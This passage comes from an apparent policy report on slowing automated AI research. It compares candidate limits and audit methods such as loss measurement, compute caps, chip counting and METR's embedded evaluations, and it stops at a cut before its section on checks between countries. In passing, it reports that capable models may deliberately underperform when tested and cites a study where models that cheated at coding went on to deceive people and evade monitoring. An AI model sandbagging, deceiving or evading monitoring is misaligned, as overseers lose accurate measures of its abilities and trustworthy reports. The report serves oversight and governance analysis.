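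A spoken account is weak evidence of a commitment, because each side can later remember it differently. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House recorded the agreement in its written account of their meeting. The commitment was narrow, but other governments could quote it. The 2026 talks produced nothing comparable on automated AI research.

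China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) makes preventing a loss of control one of its principles. The 2023 initiative also defends every country's right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and export restrictions that hold others back. China could accept a rule that people must approve each round of self-improvement without contradicting either document, but it would probably resist an agreement that locked in an American advantage.

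Chinese officials would find Amodei's plan hard to accept because it combines a future agreement with stricter controls on chip exports to China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests using trade to get an agreement on pacing. Trade measures could reward China for joining or punish it for refusing, but officials there may see punishment as the kind of coercion their documents oppose.

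### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Many American politicians oppose a slowdown because they think China would not join it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that regulation could let China win the AI race, and Trump dismissed the AI executives' warnings in September as "negative forces", Geo News reports. The administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp.

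Amodei proposes that democratic countries slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which leaves little time if that lead is a few months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead in computing power matters more, and that the United States has about nine times as much as China. China would need years to close that gap, and slowing research does not use up the lead.

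More computing power lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This implies research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. With equally capable models, the US lab could match the Chinese lab's speed using about 29 percent of its own chips, and use the rest for safety work and customers.

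The United States' advantage in computing power is larger for running AI than for improving it. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research. China would have half a unit left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, while the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

A slower pace might also set US labs back less than it seems. Parrack points out that accidents, failed training runs and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slower development would also give US labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could take much of the American lead overnight. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models, so a US slowdown would slow them too.

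These arguments are convincing for a moderate slowdown, but they depend on the US keeping its advantage in computing power. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China combined its labs' resources while American labs kept competing. For example, if a US lab had 3.5 times as many chips as each of four Chinese labs, the four together would have more than the US lab.

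Stopping automated research altogether would put the lead of US labs at greater risk. At the top of METR's range of estimates, AI had made Anthropic's progress 2.9 times as fast. If a Chinese lab got that benefit and a US lab gave it up, the US lab's 1.9-fold advantage in speed would disappear. Under a rule like the nine-month delay, the US lab would keep much of the benefit, because it could still use models that had recently been at the frontier.

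## Which measurements could define a limit

A limit on automated research needs a number that labs and regulators interpret the same way. Ideally, the number would rise with the danger, mean the same thing at every lab, and be hard for a lab to manipulate. None of the available measures meets all three criteria, but some come much closer than others.

### Training compute

The measure lawmakers use most is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. Training takes roughly six operations (additions or multiplications) per weight for every fragment of text the model reads. A model with a trillion weights that reads 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take about a month.

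President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in its law on frontier models later that year, and the FRONTIER Act would use it too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Before training begins, a lab knows roughly how many operations it will use, and an operation is the same thing at every company.

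But the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses for training. The FRONTIER Act would not have covered those models, though it might have covered a weaker model from a less efficient developer.

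A fixed threshold on training operations becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Automated research can speed up those efficiency gains, so the threshold would become outdated fastest at the labs that most need to be restrained. A lab could also use a large model to write the training data for a small one, and report only the operations used for the small one unless the rules required it to count both.

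Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably cover many of the Claude models again, along with other models that pose little danger. That would be acceptable for deciding which models to test, since a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary test, but it would be a bad way to decide which models nobody may train.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, depends on what the model has learned, not on how much computation was used to train it. A better training method lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same. For this reason, someone quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the measure "directionally much better than just compute".

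Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers could use loss to set shared limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways to harness one simple process, which is training a program to compress a huge body of text. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts it would get wrong.

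OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next fragment of code a 37 percent chance, compared with 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76.

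Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct next token a chance of around 50 percent, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Pachocki also expects existing ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then, and therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss), and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees quickly explained that this was not yet a specific proposal, and Pachocki did not say where the limit should be.

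The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an internal model, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a lab would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

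A trend based on less than a year of models could easily change. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A limit would need a better test, because at the 2026 rate an error of 0.02 in the measured loss equals nearly seven weeks of progress.

### Comparing and faking loss

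Rival labs can't yet compare their losses directly because their models divide text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways. GPT-3 used about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a one-in-four chance, its loss on that word is 1.39. Another model might split the same word into two tokens and give each a one-in-two chance. Its average loss per token would be 0.69, although it predicted the word no better.

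Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text. They would also need to have every lab use the same text, since Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December but warned that only the shapes of the two labs' curves are comparable, not their heights. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could make a shared test fairly easily.

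Cheating is harder to deal with. Labs usually want their models to look better than they are, but under a limit on loss they would want them to look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A lab could also do this gradually. It could have the model reserve 10 percent of its probability for a meaningless token, and then have its software ignore that token. Every correct token would get nine-tenths of its former probability, which would raise the loss by 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of about 0.80, hiding eight months of progress at the 2026 rate.

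Auditors who could inspect the model would catch both tricks, but they would have more trouble with changes that might be innocent. For example, a lab might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which could make their ordinary loss worse. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell whether such a change counts as cheating. But loss is at least a concrete number, and Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

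### What loss leaves out

Kaplan has a more basic objection, which is that a lab measures loss before reinforcement learning begins. To show what this misses, Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the scores, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
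|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. A statistical method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so the index can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic adapted it from Epoch AI's index, but according to the notes *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

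o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, while their loss hardly changed.

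Kaplan also worries that if such a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each of which sets tasks and scores the results. The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

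A limit on loss alone could free up computing power for the stage of training that both labs partly blamed for the accidents of summer 2026. It also might not stop recursive self-improvement. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, but they still support the limit as a first standard that labs could extend to later stages of training.

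Kaplan's examples come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in those years, but it would have caught some of the much faster progress of 2026. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so the two chief scientists disagree less than they seem to. Developers could have stopped GPT-4.5 with a limit on loss and o3 with a limit on final capability.

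Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Capability tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores can't legitimately go much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a limit based on MMLU would no longer distinguish between the best models. An index can add harder tests as models master the old ones, but the people who choose the new tests would then have some control over where the limit falls.

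### The share of computing power spent on research

Another approach is to limit the inputs to research rather than its results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out an AI Futures Project plan to cap capabilities research at 15 percent of each lab's computing power, starting in January 2027. In the paper's example of a lab without the cap, this research uses 64 percent and serving customers uses about a fifth. Most of the computing power freed by the cap would go to serving customers and safety research.

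The cap, unlike a threshold on training compute, would apply to AI agents that do research inside the lab. It would therefore limit the method even if the method produced no new model.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

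The length of the delay depends heavily on how much research slows down with less computing power. Going from 64 percent to 15 percent would leave a lab with 23 percent of the chips it would otherwise use for research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures for US and Chinese labs imply, the lab would work at about 48 percent of its normal speed, and a year's research would take about 25 months. On this simple calculation, the cap would delay the explosion by about a year if it were otherwise about a year away, and by longer if it were further off.

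The delay would be shorter if research depended less on computing power than assumed here, if labs found ways to do useful research that was counted under other categories, or if one leading lab refused to take part. Research could also keep growing under the cap. If a lab doubled its total computing power every year, 15 percent of the new total would match the original 64 percent after about two years.

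The same percentage limit would allow larger companies to do more capabilities research. If the limit were 15% of a company's chips, a company with two million chips could use 300,000 for this research, while a rival with half a million could use only 75,000. A company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. A percentage limit would therefore preserve the leader's advantage, although that might make the leader more willing to agree.

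The biggest difficulty is defining capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but concede that the term is hard to define precisely. Much safety research has both effects. For example, OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. This made models better behaved but also helped turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

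In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to get around it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They reject the simplest definition, which counts everything a lab does, because it would stop labs from using their remaining computing power for safety research. It would also restrict public access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research and not worry much about projects that use little computing power.

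This strict approach is sensible for a cap because wrongly exempting a large capabilities project would let the lab put unlimited computing power into it, while wrongly counting a safety project would only require the lab to fit it into the 15 percent. But the strict approach could discourage some of the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. Any version of the cap also depends on auditors being able to check what a lab's chips are doing.

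### Allowing only older models

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict which models a lab can use internally than how it divides its computing power. One version of this is the nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues proposed. Another is a freeze, in which labs choose a level of capability and use no model above it for AI research.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively judge a cap on computing power to be about as good as these rules or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the restriction on models has more long-term benefits.

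A made-up example shows why the timing differs. If the newest model doubles a lab's research speed and a nine-month-old model makes it 1.5 times as fast, the nine-month rule slows the lab by a quarter, while the 15 percent cap would slow it by about half. If the newest model later made research ten times as fast and a nine-month-old one only four times, the nine-month rule would slow the lab by 60 percent. The rule becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, without anyone having to measure how far it has gone.

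A model's age is easy to compare across labs, but a lab could give an old pretrained model several months of new reinforcement learning. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much capability this could add, so a model's age would have to be counted from its most recent training. The limit could instead allow labs to use any model no more capable than the ones they had nine months earlier, but this would require a reliable capability score.

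Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a lab might also get outside help by using another company's newer model, or by having its own released model do research elsewhere and bring the results back. A rule that covered only internal use would make this easier, because customers would have access to newer models than the lab's own researchers.

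Of these limits, a waiting period comes closest to addressing the danger that a misaligned model will pass on its faults. But a nine-month wait would help only if researchers used the time to look for faults and had methods that could find them.

### Measuring AI-led research directly

Limiting the share of research that AI does would be simpler, if anyone could measure it well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate how much AI had led the work.

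The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure is weak evidence. Claude models did the work and also judged who had led it. Another lab's models might apply a different standard, and a lab under a limit could change the instructions it gave the raters. The result also depends on whether raters weight a small bug fix as heavily as the design of a major experiment.

Other measures for the same company give very different results. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, while METR's central estimates suggested that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. If labs had agreed to stop when AI did "half" of their research, Anthropic would have passed the limit long ago by one measure and been only about halfway to it by another.

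Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to research speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. It would be twice as fast at 50 percent, 10 times as fast at 90 percent, and 100 times as fast at 99 percent. A rating error of a few percentage points would therefore change the estimated speed little today but greatly near full automation. These figures leave out AI's help with work that people lead, so Anthropic's real acceleration could be well above 1.35.

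Researchers have tried to measure how AI affects developers' speed with randomised trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial missed some of the tasks where AI helped most. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

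METR's best-known measure of capability has also become harder to use. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of an expanded set, so METR needed much longer tasks, which are slower and more expensive to create. METR also says that models can typically tell when someone is testing them and that capable ones may deliberately underperform. A limit on capability would give developers a reason not to look too hard for deliberate underperformance.

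Access to a lab's private data helps less than one might hope. Much of the redacted evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

People disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist observes (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024 onwards) that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case its acceleration is weak evidence of AI-led research.

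OpenAI's loss figures are some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't explain the speedup across the whole industry. Labs measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning takes place, so it can't directly explain why the loss began to fall seven times as fast in 2026. Bigger models or new ideas from human researchers might. A limit on the speed of progress would apply whatever the cause, while a limit on AI-led research would require someone to separate AI's contribution from the other causes.

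Independent tests could measure AI's abilities without relying on a lab's account of itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, that AI cannot yet automate AI research. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's work, because a model can lead many projects and still be unable to replace the researchers. Evaluators could give the same test to every lab's models, but they would need access to unreleased models to learn what the labs were using.

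These measures are too uncertain to serve as a hard limit, but they could still trigger one. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. A poor measurement might set off the trigger too early, but a company that had moved some of its chips to customers for a few months would lose much less than one that had stopped development altogether.

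## Could anyone check that the work had stopped

A lab that gives up a method needs a way to know that its rivals have given it up too. Governments have faced the same problem with weapons that a state could test or make in secret.

### Two treaties

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to detect them. A test in the open air spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, but an underground one mainly produces seismic waves, which are easy to confuse with an earthquake's. American negotiators wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, and by the end of the talks they were asking for seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered no more than three.

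The US government then paid for a worldwide network of seismographs, and seismologists got much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, so they had to measure explosions as well as detect them. The seismic magnitude of an explosion is roughly *a* + 0.75 log *Y*, where *Y* is its size in kilotons and *a* depends on the local rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, which added about 0.35 to the magnitude. Using Nevada's value of *a* for a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its size by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three.

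Some American officials used evidence of this kind to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later they ratified the treaty with new inspection rules. By 1996 detection was good enough for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. That treaty has never come into force, but its monitoring stations picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton.

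The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

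Checking for automated AI research is more like checking for biological weapons work than for nuclear tests. A fermenter can be used to grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a chip can be used to answer customers' questions or run experiments for the next model. The equipment looks the same from outside in either use. But advanced AI chips are much scarcer than fermenters, so inspectors could at least count them.

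Checks can deter breaches without catching every one. In the two-lab game, when the danger is 1 percent, a lab gains 3 by racing while its rival holds back. If it would lose 10 by getting caught, a 30 percent chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain.

### Counting the chips

Lifland points out that auditors would have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the lab claims, and that the lab is not using any others. Large sites are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary data centre. To find those, auditors would need sales records from the few companies that make advanced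 chips, and rental records from cloud companies.

Chips can also provide evidence of where they are. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that estimates a chip's location, partly from how long the chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres away. But customers choose whether to install the software.

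The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies heavily on counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach that limit. The institute calls its numbers guesses that need more study, and suggests countries could settle such details outside the treaty, as they do for inspections of nuclear plants.

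### Recording what the chips do

Once auditors know which chips a lab has, they need to know how it uses them. Larsen and Dean have the most detailed plan for this, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Their proposed 15 percent cap on capabilities research depends on it. The plan has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also links to the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For a job that runs a finished model, it identifies the model and the amount of text processed.
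2. The lab converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and the lab estimates how much of its computing power was idle.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
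4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the plan's example of a lab without a cap, 7 percent of the computing power is idle because chips are spare, broken or newly installed. Auditors would have to confirm that it is idle, since 7 percent is almost half of what the cap would allow for capabilities research. Privacy would also limit the audit, because some customers have contracts under which the lab keeps no transcripts of their conversations. Auditors could see how much text a model processed for these customers but not what the text was about.

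The 30 published projects would expose large errors better than small ones. The lab would choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. If a tenth of the computing power in this category had really gone to capabilities research, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 projects was misclassified. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 percent. To catch the error, outsiders would also have to recognise the misclassified project from a short description.

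Larsen and Dean think the basic version of their plan would fail against a lab determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even for such a lab, but nobody has tested this. If they mean 6 percent of all the lab's chips, a lab that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent. It would then work about 18 percent faster than an honest rival of the same size, if research speed grows with the square root of computing power.

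Larsen and Dean also want labs to face penalties for false reports. They would start by adding the disclosures to the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish. Violations of that law carry fines of up to $1 million, which is very little for a frontier lab, so they would soon move the figures into financial disclosures or a stricter regulation. Executives might still lie or be misled by staff, and a lab could drift into generous classifications without anyone intending to deceive. But a chief executive who could be punished for a false report would have a strong reason to check the figures first.

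Frequent reports would shorten the time in which a lab could secretly pull ahead, even if they contained some errors. The records would also help enforce other limits. For example, if labs had to wait nine months before using new models for research, auditors would have to make sure that no chip was running a newer model for that purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips needs this kind of accounting, including rules about safeguards, because a lab could follow the rules on the chips that auditors can see and break them on others.

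### Proof from the hardware

Auditors could rely less on a lab's logs if the chips produced their own evidence. Some AI chips, including the H100, can already use a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which low-level software they are running. Cloud customers use these statements to check that nobody has tampered with the machine handling their data. The statements don't reveal whether a job is capabilities research. A government that owned the chips would also have far more time and equipment to attack them than an ordinary thief.

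In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips had been used to train. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory. The lab would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat parts of those runs to see whether the resulting weights had the same fingerprints. A lab could not easily invent a harmless training run that matched them.

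A newer technique applies to finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a working prototype that uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly. A company commits to a particular model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of it, and can then prove that a given answer came from that model. Anthropic says such proofs could become one of the tools for checking that labs comply with pacing rules.

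Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer adds 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model. Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7 to 9.5 percent. Suppose a lab had committed to all its answers in advance, and a forbidden model had produced 1 percent of them. Auditors who demanded proof for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one from the forbidden model.

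This would suit a rule about which models a lab may use for research. It would be much less helpful for a cap on research, because a lab can use the same approved model to help a customer or to design an experiment. A proof about the answers a lab has declared also can't rule out undeclared ones, so auditors would still have to count the chips.

### Letting evaluators in

People who work inside a lab can notice things missing from its logs. Several companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, as Amodei had promised in his essay on pacing. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic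 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what such access can achieve. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, mostly before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees. The whole study therefore took roughly half a year's work for one person.

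The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and data on staffing and computing power. Brinsa adds that the team also learned when each model had become available to most employees. A model may start helping to build its successor at that point, but an outsider who follows only public releases can't know the date. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

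METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, such as a shortage of data or computing power. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

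METR used its access to compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders without that access could not have discovered this. If a limit had depended on the public figure, rivals would have thought Anthropic was further below it than it was.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate worry, since a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace could help rivals do the same. But because of the redactions, a rival deciding whether to hold back has to trust METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

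The study also did not verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and a cap on research would depend on such a check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the planned check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has published its own account of how it allocates computing power, in its measurements of the pace of AI development, and plans to have outsiders monitor such figures. As of METR's report, no outsider had verified them.

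Anthropic has had different powers over different pieces of METR's work:

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, published in October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact anything; it did neither |
| Study of research acceleration, published in November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
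| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Internal tools, data and colleagues | Redact only certain categories, with no veto |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call their review relatively lightweight. The terms for the embedded team are clearly better. METR can also state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But the permitted redactions include information about the design of Anthropic's models, so the public may still not see some of the evidence about how the company builds them.

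In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with employees of AI labs. Gyges thinks many of the staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. During the acceleration study, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

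In May 2026 METR nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. These facts count against the charge that METR approves whatever Anthropic does, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

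Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. Evaluators would be similarly secure if a law required labs to admit them, and they would have less to fear from any one company if several labs admitted them. METR has already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

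### Protecting people who speak up

Pasechnik's defection revealed more about the Soviet programme than years of suspicion had. Employees of an AI lab could similarly report colleagues they saw secretly using a method that the lab had promised to give up. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

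Employees who speak up can lose a lot without being fired. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them. A law that protects only safety staff might also leave out the engineers most likely to see forbidden research.

If 300 people knew about a breach and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them would report it that year. This kind of estimate can be too optimistic. The Soviet programme involved far more people and stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. The people in it faced a police state. AI employees in California do not, but employees in some other countries that join an agreement might.

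Automation makes whistleblowing less reliable. As AI agents take over more of a lab's research, fewer people need to know what the lab is working on. A project that once needed 300 people might need only ten, and the chance that someone reports it within a year would fall from 95 percent to 10 percent.

### Checks between countries

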